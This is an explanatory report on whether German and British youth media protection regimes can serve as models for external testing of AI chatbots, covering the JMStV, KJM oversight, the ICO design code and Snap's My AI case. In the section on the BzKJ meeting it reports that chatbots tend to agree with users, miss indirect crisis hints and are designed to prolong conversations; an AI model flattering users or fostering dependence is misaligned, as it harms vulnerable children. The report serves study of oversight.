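# Youth media protection regimes as precedent for external testing of AI products

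## Youth media protection law and the external testing of AI: the background

Youth media protection consists of the laws that limit what media and online services may show or do to people under 18, and the bodies that enforce those laws. It began with films and printed matter, spread to broadcasting, video games and websites, and now covers chatbots. It matters to the oversight of AI because outsiders have long examined products under it with legal authority, and authorities have long restricted the product or penalised the company when the result was bad.

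Youth media protection can conflict with other rights. The FSM, a German association for the self-regulation of online companies on youth protection, describes the aim as reconciling the protection of minors with freedom of speech, the ban on censorship and parents' right to bring up their own children. The main German statute for online media, the Interstate Treaty on the Protection of Minors in the Media (JMStV), is an agreement among the federal states that classifies content by the harm it can do. If material could impair a child's development, for instance by causing excessive fear or encouraging violent attitudes, the provider must ensure that children of the affected age do not normally encounter it. Providers may offer pornography and anything on the federal list of media harmful to minors only to adults in closed user groups. Child sexual abuse material and the glorification of violence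 are illegal for everyone.

### Classification, monitoring and design duties

The oldest tool is pre-release examination, a classification that must be complete before the product reaches the public. Examiners watch a film or play a game and decide from what age it is suitable. German law requires an age label on a computer game before anyone distributes it. According to Better Internet for Kids' *Country profile 2026* (2026), an overview of German policy, examiners can now also weigh risks from interaction between users, such as cyberbullying.

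Nobody can examine the whole internet in advance, so online youth protection is mostly monitoring. Staff search services already on the market, take complaints, and pursue the breaches they find.

Design duties, a more recent addition, cover how a company builds and configures a service, such as who can contact a child, what the default settings are and how a feed picks the next video. A set of design standards is called a design code. Design duties often include age assurance, which is any method of establishing a user's age, from estimation to identity documents. Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the 2022 law on online services, imposes a design duty by requiring platforms open to minors to take appropriate and proportionate measures to protect minors' privacy, safety and security.

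British figures help explain the turn towards design. Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), a summary of the communications regulator's research, reports that nearly three-quarters of 11- to 17-year-olds said they had seen harmful content online, and 35% of children said they saw it while scrolling their feed. Age labels on individual videos are of limited use if the feed keeps showing children unsuitable ones.

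### Who does what

Germany divides youth media protection among many institutions, partly because the federal states regulate broadcasting. The descriptions below draw on the FSM and Better Internet for Kids.

- The 14 state media authorities license private radio and television and supervise online services.
- The Commission for the Protection of Minors in the Media (KJM), whose 12 members come from the state media authorities and from state and federal youth authorities, is the central body for applying the JMStV and also evaluates age verification systems.
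- jugendschutz.net, a joint office that the states' youth ministers founded, checks online services and reports breaches to the KJM and, where necessary, to the industry body responsible.
- The FSM has been a recognised self-regulation body for online media since 2005, which means that the industry funds it and German law protects its decisions on youth protection, within limits.
- The USK, the games industry's counterpart, assigns age ratings to computer games together with the state youth authorities.
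- The Federal Agency for Child and Youth Protection in the Media (BzKJ) keeps the list of harmful media and, through an office called KidD, enforces the DSA's structural duties towards minors on platforms in Germany.

Under this arrangement, industry bodies apply the law first and a public authority supervises them. The German name for it is "regulated self-regulation", and the more general term is co-regulation.

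Britain relies on two regulators. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law and wrote a design code for services that children are likely to use. Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, a job that its *Children's online experiences research report* (2026) describes as making online services safer for users, especially children.

The European Commission proposes EU legislation and supervises the largest platforms itself. Its AI Office, a department inside the Commission, oversees providers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. Most other online services fall under the country-of-origin rule, which leaves supervision mainly to the member state where the company is established. A German authority that finds a fault in a service based in Dublin may therefore have to work through the Irish authorities.

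### External testing and the four levels of access

External testing is the examination of a product's behaviour by someone other than the company that makes it. The tester may be a regulator, a youth protection office, a university group or a newspaper. An independent audit, in which an outside firm checks the company's compliance, also counts, although the company usually chooses and pays that firm. How much any of these testers can find out depends heavily on their access.

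The lowest level is a consumer account, called a test account when it is used for testing. The tester signs up as an ordinary user, here usually posing as a child, and records what happens. In *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues (2025) opened accounts with stated ages of 13 and 18 on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram and assessed 3,000 videos by hand. On YouTube, when the accounts only scrolled, 15% of the videos recommended to accounts with a stated age of 13 were harmful, compared with 8.17% for those with a stated age of 18. Harmful videos appeared on the younger accounts after an average of three minutes and six seconds. The method needs no help from the company and shows the service roughly as a child would see it. However, it cannot explain the result, because a recommendation system that ignores age looks much the same from outside as one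 that uses age badly.

An application programming interface (API) lets a tester's own software send requests to an AI model. The tester can send thousands of questions in an afternoon, keep the settings fixed and repeat each question as often as they like. However, an API often gives access to the model without the app around it. Age checks, parental controls, the memory of earlier chats and some of the filters may be part of the app, so a child using the app may not encounter a failure found through the API, and a good result through the API does not show that the app is safe.

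Internal documents show what the company knew and decided. They include test results, incident logs and, where personal data is involved, the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), in which the company analyses the risks of its use of personal data and how it reduces them. A tester can use these documents to ask why a known problem stayed in the product. But they are the company's own account, so somebody still has to compare them with how the product behaves.

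Access to the model itself allows the deepest testing. The tester holds or can run the weights, the numbers set in training that determine what the model does. The tester can then remove filters, compare versions, study the model's internal workings, or retrain it slightly to see whether its refusals hide a dangerous ability. Anyone can do this with a model whose weights are public, but testing other models this way requires the developer's consent or legal authority.

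A film examiner never needed such a ladder. The copy on the screen is the whole product, and the audience gets the same one.

### How a chatbot differs from a film or a website

General-purpose AI means AI models that can do many different tasks, and the chatbots (such as ChatGPT) and agents built on them. An AI companion is a chatbot that a company designs, or a person uses, to simulate a friendship, romance or other personal relationship. The categories overlap because a teenager can use a general-purpose chatbot for homework and also confide in it as a friend.

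A chatbot generates its output afresh for each user, so there is no content to classify before a child types a question, and an examiner would have to guess the details on which the answer depends. *Zwischen Suchmaschine und Gesprächspartner* (2026), a study by the state media authority Landesanstalt für Medien NRW on how people use chatbots for political information, found that the content of answers depends strongly on the wording of the request and on whether the system draws on current web pages in the background. Earlier use and personal preferences can also shape an answer without the user being able to tell. Although the study concerns political information, the mechanism is not specific to that subject.

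Output also varies between runs. A language model typically picks each next piece of text partly by chance, so the same question can get a sound answer one time and a bad one the next. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one out of every 200 conversations of a certain kind, independently each time. If children hold a million such conversations, about 5,000 will contain dangerous advice. Yet a tester who holds 50 has a 78% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need about 600 to have a 95% chance of catching the fault at least once.

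When the company updates the model, or the instructions and filters around it, earlier test results may no longer describe the current product. Films do not have this problem, though websites and games do to a degree. Personalised feeds had already broken the assumption that everyone sees the same thing, but a video in a feed is still a fixed object, so a second examiner can watch it and disagree with the first. With an AI companion, the harm may also lie in weeks of growing attachment, without any single message that an examiner would object to.

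In *Kinder- und Jugendmedienschutz und Künstliche Intelligenz*, a legal opinion for the German regulator KJM, Ukrow (2023) called the overlap between youth media protection and generative AI largely unknown territory. Ukrow expected the quantity and quality of AI-generated disinformation to exceed regulators' ability to detect it, and described "black boxes", systems whose workings outsiders cannot inspect, as a barrier to effective protection. Ukrow also asked whether the law should bind AI developers as well as the services that carry media content. This question matters for testing because a fault in one model can appear in every product built on it.

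### How many children use chatbots

Most teenagers in the countries with good data have used AI, and a minority use it for companionship. In June 2026 the polling firm YouGov surveyed 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds and 1,138 parents for the think tank interface. Galissaire (2026) reports in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* that 40% of the 11- and 12-year-olds use general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, while parents put the figure at 26%. In the same age group, 16% regularly use AI companions, although most of these services' terms restrict access for children under 13. Of the generative AI users in this age group, 14% confide in it.

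Half of the regular companion users in the French sample reported negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all the teenagers. Galissaire rightly does not conclude that the product caused this difference, since unhappy teenagers may be more likely to seek out a companion.

In Germany the annual JIM study covers 12- to 19-year-olds. According to Glöckler, Feierabend and colleagues (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, the share who use at least one AI application rose from 62% in 2024 to 91% in 2025. EconoTimes' *German Survey Finds 92% of Teenagers Have Used AI Applications* (2026) gives the figure in the 2026 edition as 92%, which leaves little room for growth. The purposes for which teenagers use AI are now changing. bildungsklick's *JIM-Studie 2026 veröffentlicht* (2026) reports that 47% regularly use it to look for information, eight percentage points more than the year before,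 and that teenagers also take health questions and personal worries to it.

British numbers are lower, partly because the sample starts younger. Ofcom found that 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds use AI, and that 11% have used it as someone to talk to or as a friend. Insurance Journal (2026) reported on a survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland. In it, 51% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 37% for psychologists, 61% for parents and 68% for friends.

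Parents are badly placed to check AI products themselves. French parents underestimated how much the youngest children use AI. In Common Sense Media's *What Kids and Families Think About AI Across the EU* (2026), only 17% of parents said they know much about AI safety features, while 77% supported strong regulation.

### The question and four answers to it

There are four main positions on whether youth media protection can serve as a model for the external testing and oversight of general-purpose AI, including for risks unrelated to children.

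Ukrow suggested that Germany's supervised industry bodies could serve as a model for AI, at least in youth protection. A broader version of this view would extend them to AI as a whole. A second camp prefers design duties like Britain's, which require a company to build its service to a set standard and write its own risk assessment. Advocates of pre-release examination want the assessment finished before the public gets the product, as with game ratings. The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, follows the same principle and would require chatbot providers to evaluate risks before going to market. Sceptics argue that a system for deciding which finished works suit which ages has little to offer for AI, because the product is never finished and many of its gravest risks do not depend on the user's age.

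## Germany: industry bodies decide first, a state commission supervises them

Ukrow suggests that Germany's system of supervised industry bodies, in place since 2003, could serve as a model for AI. A company that joins a recognised self-regulation body answers to that body first for most alleged breaches of youth protection law. The state commission, the KJM, can act against the company only if the body fails to act or decides outside its margin of discretion, the range within which its decision stands even if the KJM disagrees.

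### The case for letting industry bodies go first

One argument for letting industry bodies decide first is speed, because they can revise their guidelines without a legislature, while all 16 federal states have to agree to a change in the JMStV. Bitkom (2022), the association of the German digital industry, was objecting to a draft of the latest reform in June 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the reformed treaty did not take effect until 1 December 2025.

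Letting industry bodies decide first also has advantages in expertise and cooperation. In its report for 2024, the FSM describes itself as a bridge between international services and German law, and offers its members legal certainty about the measures they have to take. A company has more reason to show an unfinished feature to an adviser who can explain how to comply than to an authority that can fine it.

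There is also a constitutional argument for letting industry bodies decide first. Germany bans censorship, and a ministry that decided which websites were fit for teenagers would come close to it. If an industry body settles most disputes, officials judge far less speech. Ukrow argues that control over media content must not rest solely with the state, any one group in society or AI systems.

State officials make a more practical case. *Jugendschutzkommission sieht Plattformen in der Pflicht* (Schmidt, 2026) reports on a KJM event in October 2026, where Sandra Gerken, a state secretary from Schleswig-Holstein, said that bans and purely state measures would not be enough and that platforms had to take responsibility. The KJM's chair, Eva-Maria Sommer, argued for further rules, saying that 80% of children and adolescents encounter content online that is unsuitable for their age. That figure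 also reflects poorly on a system more than 20 years old, although many of the services that children use are based abroad, where German bodies have limited reach.

### What the treaty bans and restricts

The German federal states' *Jugendmedienschutz-Staatsvertrag* (JMStV, 2002) sorts content into three grades. The grade determines who may see the content and whether membership of an industry body protects the company.

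| Grade | Examples | Who may have access online | Does membership protect the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned outright | Child sexual abuse material, Nazi propaganda, glorification of violence, instructions for certain serious crimes | Nobody | No |
| Adults only | Pornography, other media on the federal list, content that could obviously do serious harm to a child's development | Adults in a closed user group | Yes |
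| Restricted by age | Content that could impair the development of younger users | Users above the age limit, which can be 6, 12, 16 or 18 | Yes |

The outright ban applies to users of all ages and includes some content that is dangerous whoever reads it, such as instructions for murder or causing an explosion. German youth protection law therefore already covers one of the risks people associate with general-purpose AI.

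A provider of age-restricted content can comply by putting up a technical barrier, attaching an age label that filter software can read, or limiting the hours when the content is available. A website can still meet its duty by showing adult-rated material only between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m., a rule that comes from television. News and political reporting are exempt unless there is no legitimate interest in presenting the material that way.

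Since the reform, examiners setting an age limit can also consider features that are a permanent part of a service and pose a substantial risk to children. The treaty lists contact functions, purchases, gambling-like mechanisms, the transfer of user data to third parties without consent, and mechanisms that encourage excessive use. This could matter a great deal for AI companions. If a company designs one to keep teenagers talking, an examiner could in principle raise the age limit because of that design, even without finding any unacceptable messages.

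### The KJM and the bodies it recognises

The KJM has ten members. The state media authorities name eight of them, including two specialists in technical youth protection, and the states' youth authorities name the other two. It had twelve members before the reform, according to the older text in the legal database Gesetze Bayern, and many descriptions still give that number. Members serve for five years and take no instructions. People who work for broadcasters, online providers, EU institutions or the constitutional organs of the federation and the states cannot be members.

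Legally, the KJM is an organ of whichever state media authority is responsible for a case. The KJM decides by majority and gives written reasons, and the authority must base its own decision on the KJM's. A smaller examination committee can decide in the KJM's place, but only unanimously.

The KJM also decides which industry bodies to recognise. A body is entitled to recognition if it has:

- independent and expert examiners, including people from groups in society that work on youth protection;
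- adequate funding from a large number of providers;
- guidelines for its examiners that are capable of producing effective protection;
- rules of procedure on the scope of its checks, on sanctions and on the review of decisions, which youth welfare organisations must also be able to request;
- a guarantee that it hears the company before deciding and explains the decision in writing;
- a complaints office.

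The KJM can withdraw recognition, wholly or in part, if the body no longer meets these conditions or if its decisions depart from the treaty. It owes no compensation for the body's losses.

The funding condition presumably exists so that no single company can threaten a body's budget. It would be harder to meet in general-purpose AI, where a few developers build the leading models. Even with many funders, examiners may not be independent of an industry that pays them.

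### What membership gives a company

Suppose an FSM panel finds a video suitable from the age of 12, but the KJM would have said 16. If the panel's view is defensible, the KJM cannot act against the company. It can act only if the panel's decision, or its failure to decide, exceeded the legal limits of the panel's margin of discretion. The treaty does not define those limits, but under German administrative law a decision-maker generally exceeds such a margin by getting the facts wrong, failing to follow its own procedure, misreading the law or relying on irrelevant considerations.

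Broadcasters must meet stricter conditions for this protection than online companies. If a broadcaster could have submitted a programme for examination, it has to show that it did so before transmission and then followed the body's requirements. An online provider only has to belong to a recognised body or accept its rules, so it can be protected for material that no examiner saw before publication. This is hard to avoid when a service publishes thousands of items a day, but it means that FSM membership is not evidence that anyone has tested a product.

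The law also promotes membership of recognised bodies. Whenever the KJM, a state media authority or jugendschutz.net accuses a provider of a breach, it must tell the provider that it could join one and explain the legal consequences of joining.

Membership in the industry body does not protect a company if its content is banned outright. The KJM can then act at once, without consulting the industry body. In effect, the states decided to tolerate reasonable differences of opinion about age limits, but not about the most serious material.

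### One complaint from start to finish

The following hypothetical case shows how the treaty would apply to a German video site that belongs to the FSM and has no age barrier on clips suitable only for viewers aged 16 and over.

1. jugendschutz.net finds the clips during its checks and sees a possible breach.
2. Because the site is an FSM member, jugendschutz.net sends its notice to the FSM first. If the site belonged to no recognised body, jugendschutz.net would notify the provider and inform the KJM straight away.
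3. The FSM has one week to open a proceeding and tell jugendschutz.net that it has done so. If the FSM does nothing, jugendschutz.net informs the KJM.
4. The FSM hears the provider, decides whether the clips breach the treaty, and gives its reasons in writing. It can impose the sanctions in its own rules of procedure.
5. If the KJM takes up the case, it asks whether the FSM stayed within its margin of discretion. If so, the matter ends there. If not, the KJM can object to the decision, demand that the FSM reverse it, and decide on measures against the provider.
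6. The media authority of the state where the provider is based issues the order. Depending on the breach, it can require changes, have content blocked or impose a fine.
7. The provider can challenge the order in court. With banned or adults-only content, it has to comply while the challenge is pending.

The one-week deadline applies only to opening the proceeding. The FSM must pursue complaints promptly, but the treaty sets no deadline for its decision. In a chatbot case, the developer may have replaced the model before the panel meets.

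The treaty does not apply to online platforms and other intermediary services where the EU's Digital Services Act applies, and acting against a company in another member state requires additional steps. The German procedure works best for content that a German company publishes itself.

### Approving age checks before launch

For years the KJM decided which age checks were good enough for adults-only content. It published criteria for age verification systems, and companies could ask it for a favourable assessment of a system or a concept.

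The criteria separate identification, which establishes that a person is an adult, from authentication, which establishes at each later visit that the person logging in is the one who was identified. Both have to work, because a careful passport check achieves little if a teenager can then log in with a parent's password. Ukrow doubted that identification still required a face-to-face check, given what facial recognition can do, and noted that the KJM had already approved concepts that use biometrics.

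Approval is voluntary, but a company that uses an unapproved system risks the authorities later finding it inadequate. According to Ukrow, approval is meant to give companies some certainty for planning. Approval also has commercial value. The FSM certified several youth protection tools in 2024, and in its report an executive of the age-check company Yoti presents the FSM's approval as proof that Yoti can meet the standards of regulated markets.

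Since December 2025 the recognised bodies have assessed age verification systems, and the KJM supervises the results. The KJM still sets the criteria, but it needs the bodies' agreement, which gives them something close to a veto over the standard they apply. The company chooses which body assesses its system. The body sends its decision and reasons to the KJM, which has three months to declare an approval invalid or impose conditions. To do either, the KJM has to show that the body overstepped its margin of discretion. This was the disputed point when the KJM rejected the FSM's approval of the filter program JusProg.

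The new arrangement is probably faster, and it spreads the work. But a company can take its system to the body it expects to be most lenient. Common criteria reduce this risk, and the three-month review reduces it further if the KJM has the staff to carry it out.

The approval procedure is the treaty's closest precedent for testing AI products before launch. But the examiners assess only the age check, not the service behind it, so parents can't learn from an approval how a chatbot treats the 16-year-olds it admits. The rules for filter software are stricter than those for age checks. Makers must submit the software for assessment, and the recognised body must review its approval at least every three years. Three years between reviews would be far too long for a chatbot.

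### A youth mode in operating systems

The reform also places a duty on companies that supply operating systems for phones, computers and other devices. If the KJM determines that children commonly use a system, its supplier must build in a youth protection mode in which a parent can enter the child's age. With an age set, the treaty requires the system to do the following:

- allow browsers to reach only search engines with a safe-search function, unless a parent unlocks others;
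- allow new apps only from stores that take the age setting into account and have an automated age-rating system;
- open only apps that match the child's age or that a parent has unlocked;
- let parents block individual apps and browsers.

The KJM must recognise the automated rating system, and a recognised self-regulation body must run it. A device stays unrestricted unless somebody activates the mode, according to a paper from the Berlin state parliament (Abgeordnetenhaus Berlin).

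The duty applies one year after the KJM announces which operating systems it covers. The treaty gave the KJM until 1 December 2026 to decide, so the duty should start by about 1 December 2027, the date that Neowin's *Germany gets closer to mandating age assurance at OS level* reports. Systems already in production can have up to three years from the announcement, and devices already on the market that cannot receive updates are exempt. The states must evaluate the reform in late 2028, three years after it took effect, when the youth mode may have been compulsory for only a year.

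Bitkom objected to the 2022 draft, arguing that a prescribed mechanism would undercut tailored products, including some that gave far better protection, and would stop companies from adapting their systems to new habits. The final treaty partly meets this objection by letting an app with its own approved youth protection stay available whatever age the parent has entered, as long as the app takes that age into account.

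A chatbot app rated 16 would not open on a phone set for a 12-year-old unless a parent unlocked it, but the same chatbot may remain available on its website, because the browser rule concerns search engines and a child can type in the address. This part of the law also involves little external testing. The supplier of the operating system declares that its youth mode complies, and the KJM publishes the declaration.

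### What the case numbers count

Anyone can report online content to the FSM's hotline. In 2024 it received 25,536 reports, the second-highest total since it opened in 1997, after 30,573 in 2023. The FSM's legal team, which examines each report, found that 17,395 of the 2024 reports, or 68%, concerned content that broke German youth protection law.

More than 95% of the confirmed cases were either pornography without an age check (8,529) or child sexual abuse material (8,077). The rest were extreme violence (318), content classified as harmful to minors (249) and hate crime (222). All the abuse material on German servers was removed, on average 1.5 days after it was reported. The FSM refers material on foreign servers to partner hotlines, and 93% of it was gone after four weeks.

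These are good results, but they are weak evidence for co-regulation. The hotline counts reports about any website, so its totals do not show how strictly the FSM treats its own members. Abuse material is banned outright, so the margin of discretion does not apply, and it is usually easy to establish whether a pornographic site has an age check. Better evidence would be how often recognised bodies rule against their members and how often the KJM finds that a body has overstepped its margin. Although the hotline is part of "self-regulation", industry does not pay for it alone. The EU co-finances it, and the FSM describes federal funding as essential to its future.

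None of the hotline's categories covers how an interactive product behaves over time. The FSM's long experience of judging whether an item breaks the law will help with an AI-generated image, but less with a chatbot that gradually encourages a teenager's eating disorder.

### How the system has approached generative AI

Ukrow's legal opinion for the KJM, completed in December 2023, concluded that the treaty's content rules apply whether a person or a machine produced the content, so a provider is liable for making banned AI-generated material available. Ukrow also argued that the treaty's references to "virtual depictions" include the output of generative AI. On this reading, the treaty already banned AI-generated glorification of violence and sexualised images of children, and the states did not need to amend it.

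According to the opinion, the treaty did not then cover risks from interaction, a gap that the 2025 reform has partly closed. Developing or using AI did not oblige a company to appoint a youth protection officer, an expert who advises it from the inside. Germany licenses national broadcasters, but the licence covers the broadcaster and its programme as a whole, not the tools used to make it, so the authorities could not use it as a permit for AI.

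The opinion also described the conformity assessments in the EU's draft AI Act as a first but underdeveloped step towards co-regulation. Ukrow had only youth protection in mind, so advocates who want to extend the German model to every risk of general-purpose AI go well beyond the opinion.

The most direct contact between German youth protection officials and AI companies took place outside the KJM's system. On 9 June 2026 the federal agency BzKJ held an online meeting with about 20 experts and representatives of OpenAI, Snap and Microsoft. According to the agency's record of the meeting, *#ZUKUNFTSWERKSTATT* (2026), chatbots usually recognise a direct mention of a crisis at first, but become much less reliable as a conversation goes on. They often miss indirect hints that a person would probably notice. They also tend to agree with users, and many companies design them to prolong conversations.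 A single-digit percentage of users appears to develop problems, which is still a large number of children.

The experts made three proposals for regulation. The AI Act's high-risk category would include chatbots that answer questions about mental health. Companies would have to report to a central office any incidents that harm children's mental health. In a German "red-teaming" study, testers completely independent of the companies would send chatbots realistic messages in which children describe psychological problems directly or only hint at them, and look for failures in the responses.

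Participants also discussed changes to the products, including session limits, quick referral to human help and less simulated emotion. One suggestion was to consider subscriptions, so that companies would depend less on keeping children online. The meeting could not bind anyone. It is useful for external testing mainly because of the study design, which would extend the chatbot tests that jugendschutz.net has begun, and the proposal for incident reports, which would let testers start from failures that have already happened.

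### What an AI version would need

An AI version of the German system would need a recognised body, a written standard and a supervisor able to overrule the body. The rules for recognition would transfer fairly easily, except for the requirement of many funders. Admitting the thousands of companies that build products on a small number of models could help meet that requirement. Companies would also need a reason to join, which in Germany is that non-members have to deal with the KJM directly. Without a credible authority behind it, an AI body would probably attract few members and have little power over them.

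The standard is more difficult. "Could impair a child's development" is vague, but examiners can apply it because age limits and decades of earlier decisions guide them. Nobody has a comparable body of decisions for chatbots. A written standard would have to specify how many conversations to run, how long they should last, which version of the product to test and which updates require a new test. The experience reported at the BzKJ meeting shows that length matters, because a chatbot could pass a test of single questions and still fail to protect a teenager an hour into a conversation.

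The supervisor would need the means to check the industry body's work. KJM members can check a doubtful age rating by watching the film, but to check a doubtful report on an AI model they would have to repeat at least some of the tests, which takes access to the product, computing power and technical staff. Two specialists on a commission of ten would not be enough. Three months would also be a long time to leave a doubtful approval in force.

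Some risks should go straight to the state supervisor. Ukrow cites German constitutional case law under which the public has to accept the remaining risk of research only if harm on an apocalyptic scale is practically impossible, and is not sure that AI meets this test. A margin of discretion is a poor fit for such dangers because it lets debatable decisions stand. The JMStV already lets the KJM act directly against the worst content. A similar AI law would need to list the capabilities and failures, such as substantial help with building a biological weapon, on which the supervisor could act without waiting for the industry body.

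## The United Kingdom: a design code and the company's own risk assessment

In Britain the company that builds a service makes the first judgement about it, whereas in Germany an industry body usually does this for its members. The British company has to analyse the risks to children before launch and be ready to show the analysis to the data protection regulator, the ICO. Such an analysis suits a chatbot better than an age label does, because it covers how the service works and not only single pieces of content. But a regulator may end up judging the written analysis instead of the product.

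### The case for regulating design

Elizabeth Denham, then Information Commissioner, wrote in the foreword to the ICO's code, *Age appropriate design*, that one in five UK internet users is a child, but nobody designed the internet for them. Companies use children's data to keep them online longer, choose what they see and target advertising at them. Children who took part in the ICO's research called these practices "nosy", "rude" and a "bit freaky".

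Parents can do little about this, because often their only choice is to keep a child off a service altogether, and the child then loses its benefits. The ICO therefore puts the responsibility on the provider, which knows how the service works and can change it.

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2020), the code exists largely because campaigners insisted on amendments while the data protection bill was going through Parliament. One of the most prominent groups was the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online. In *The Age Appropriate Design Code can protect children from AI harms*, the group extends the case for the code to chatbots, warning that AI services can profile and manipulate children, encourage emotional dependence and misuse their data. It argues that companies can prevent much of this by collecting less data and choosing protective default settings.

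5Rights also cites reports that people used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to generate child sexual abuse material. Data protection law covers only part of this problem because it governs the use of personal data, and an image of an entirely invented child may contain none.

### The code's legal force

Section 123 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* requires the Information Commissioner to write a code on age-appropriate design, after consulting children and parents among others. The Commissioner issued the code in August 2020 and gave companies until 2 September 2021 to adapt.

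The ICO can penalise a company for breaking the underlying law, mainly the UK GDPR (the British version of the EU's data protection regulation), but not for breaching the code alone. However, the ICO must take the code into account when it judges whether a service has complied with that law, and courts must do so wherever the code is relevant. A company that ignores a standard will therefore find it harder to show that it uses children's data fairly. Fines for serious breaches of the law can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

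The ICO is more likely to give a company time to fix a problem if the company has a well-documented case for its approach. It is more likely to take formal action if the company ignored clear evidence that children were using the service and were at significant risk.

### Which services the code covers

The code applies to online services "likely to be accessed by children", meaning anyone under 18, even if the company did not have children in mind. Parliament chose this wording because laws elsewhere had covered only services designed for children and missed many that children used. The ICO interprets "likely" as more probable than not. Whether a service meets this test depends on how much it appeals to children and what the company does to keep them out.

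General-purpose chatbots that admit teenagers clearly meet this test, because so many British children use AI. A companion app for adults can stay outside the code by keeping children out, but merely asking users their age is unlikely to be enough. Lewis Silkin's *ICO continues to show teeth when it comes to protecting children's data* (2026) reports that John Edwards, Denham's successor, rejected simple self-declaration of age.

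The statute also excludes "preventive or counselling services". The ICO reads this as covering apps that specifically offer children online counselling, while general wellbeing apps remain within the code. The provider of a therapy chatbot for teenagers could argue that the code does not apply to it, although ordinary data protection law still would. Parliament is unlikely to have had such chatbots in mind when it passed the exclusion in 2018.

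### The fifteen standards

The ICO describes the standards as flexible. They set aims and leave the technical solution to the company, which must meet every standard relevant to its service.

| Aim | What the standards require |
|---|---|
| Put children first | Treat the child's best interests as a primary consideration; carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) |
| Know who is a child | Establish users' ages with a certainty that fits the risk, or give every user the same protection |
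| Use less data | Collect only what the service needs; share children's data only for a compelling reason; avoid uses shown to harm their wellbeing |
| Start from safe settings | Set privacy to high, and switch location tracking and profiling off, unless there is a compelling reason not to |
| Avoid manipulation | Do not nudge children into giving unnecessary data or weakening their privacy settings |
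| Explain and give control | Use language children understand; show them when a parent is monitoring them; provide tools for reporting concerns and exercising their rights |
| Keep promises | Enforce the service's own published rules, including age limits |
| Cover devices | Build tools for meeting the code into connected toys and other devices |

Several of the code's standards matter for chatbots. A company whose terms set a minimum age of 13 has to enforce that limit, which companies that run companion services evidently struggle to do. Under the profiling standard, a company may profile a child only if it protects the child from harmful effects, such as recommendations that damage their health.

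The standards address emotional dependence less well. The rule on nudging concerns data and privacy settings, so it does not cover a chatbot that pleads with a teenager to keep talking. The rule on harmful uses of data could cover that behaviour, but only for uses "shown to be detrimental", and research on AI companions is still at an early stage. The DPIA is therefore important here, because it requires the company to consider harms that are not yet proven.

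### A children's DPIA, step by step

The ICO requires a DPIA for any online service that children are likely to use, and the code divides the assessment into seven steps. In the following hypothetical case, a company wants to add a memory feature to a chatbot open to users aged 13 and over. The software will write a short summary after each conversation and draw on these summaries in later ones.

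1. **Identify the need.** Memory significantly changes how the chatbot uses data, so the company needs a new or revised DPIA. It has to finish before launch, early enough for the results to influence the design.
2. **Describe the processing.** The company records what the summaries contain, how long it keeps them and who else receives them, such as an outside supplier of the AI model. It includes inferences, for example that a user seems lonely, and its own commercial interest in users who come back.
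3. **Consult.** The ICO expects larger companies to seek the views of children or parents in most cases. Researchers could show 13-year-olds the settings page and ask them what the chatbot will remember. The company should also consider independent advice from experts on child development.
4. **Assess necessity and proportionality.** Perhaps the chatbot could work almost as well if it forgot everything after each session, or remembered only what users chose to save. The company also states its legal basis for using the data and explains how it meets each of the 15 standards.
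5. **Assess the risks.** The ICO's list includes grooming, harmful content, low self-esteem, compulsive use and lost sleep. A chatbot that asks about yesterday's quarrel may give a lonely teenager a reason to return every night. A brother or sister who opens the app might find a summary that mentions self-harm. The company rates the likelihood and severity of each harm, and even an unlikely harm can count as a high risk if it is grave enough.
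6. **Choose measures.** The company could switch memory off by default for under-18s, delete summaries after 30 days and exclude health and sexuality. Privacy and safety can conflict here. If the software discards every mention of self-harm, it cannot recognise that the same child has raised it three nights running.
7. **Record the result and act on it.** The company builds the measures into the product and records the advice of its data protection officer, if it has one. If it identifies a high risk that it is not reducing, it must consult the ICO before going ahead. Publishing the DPIA is good practice but not compulsory.

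The method covers many of the right questions about a chatbot, but none of its seven steps requires an outsider to test the product. A careful company would run thousands of simulated conversations before rating a risk as unlikely, but the code lets the company decide whether to do so.

### The My AI case

My AI, a chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat, was an early test of this method on generative AI. Snap, the app's maker, built it on OpenAI's GPT technology. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) describes how it worked. When a user wrote to My AI, Snap sent OpenAI the message, some earlier messages, the user's age group, their city if they had shared their location, and Snap's instructions for the chatbot. Snap then checked OpenAI's answer against a list of terms and showed an error message if the answer contained any of them.

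#### From launch to the preliminary notice

Snap began considering a feature like My AI in January 2023, dated its first data protection impact assessment (DPIA) 24 February, and released My AI to paying subscribers three days later. All British users had it by 19 April. In the weeks before that, about 35.5% of its daily users were aged 13 to 17.

Snap had asked the ICO for a meeting in March, with My AI on the draft agenda, but they did not meet until 20 April, the day after the wider release. The ICO then asked informally for the DPIA. Snap declined, calling it a "live document", and offered to answer general questions instead. The ICO made a formal demand on 19 May and had complete copies of all four existing versions by 5 June, more than three months after teenagers began using the chatbot.

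On 6 October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice, a formal warning to which the company may respond before a final decision. According to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023), a final notice could have forced Snap to withdraw My AI from British users until it had assessed the risks adequately. The provisional findings alleged five gaps:

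- **Description.** Snap had not explained clearly how it used conversations for advertising, how long it kept different kinds of data, or what sensitive information users were likely to share.
- **Necessity.** It had not considered how a conversational chatbot differed from a search function, or how that might change what people told it.
- **Risks.** It had not assessed the risks of advertising to teenagers, of handling sensitive data on a large scale, or of teenagers failing to understand how the technology used their data.
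- **Measures.** The DPIAs described the risks as "compounded" for teenagers, but the two versions that preceded the launches contained no extra protection for them. Snap also relied on an in-app warning against sharing confidential information, then removed it without explanation.
- **Consultation.** All four versions recorded a high remaining risk to teenagers. Snap should then have consulted the ICO before launch, and it did not.

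#### The revised assessment

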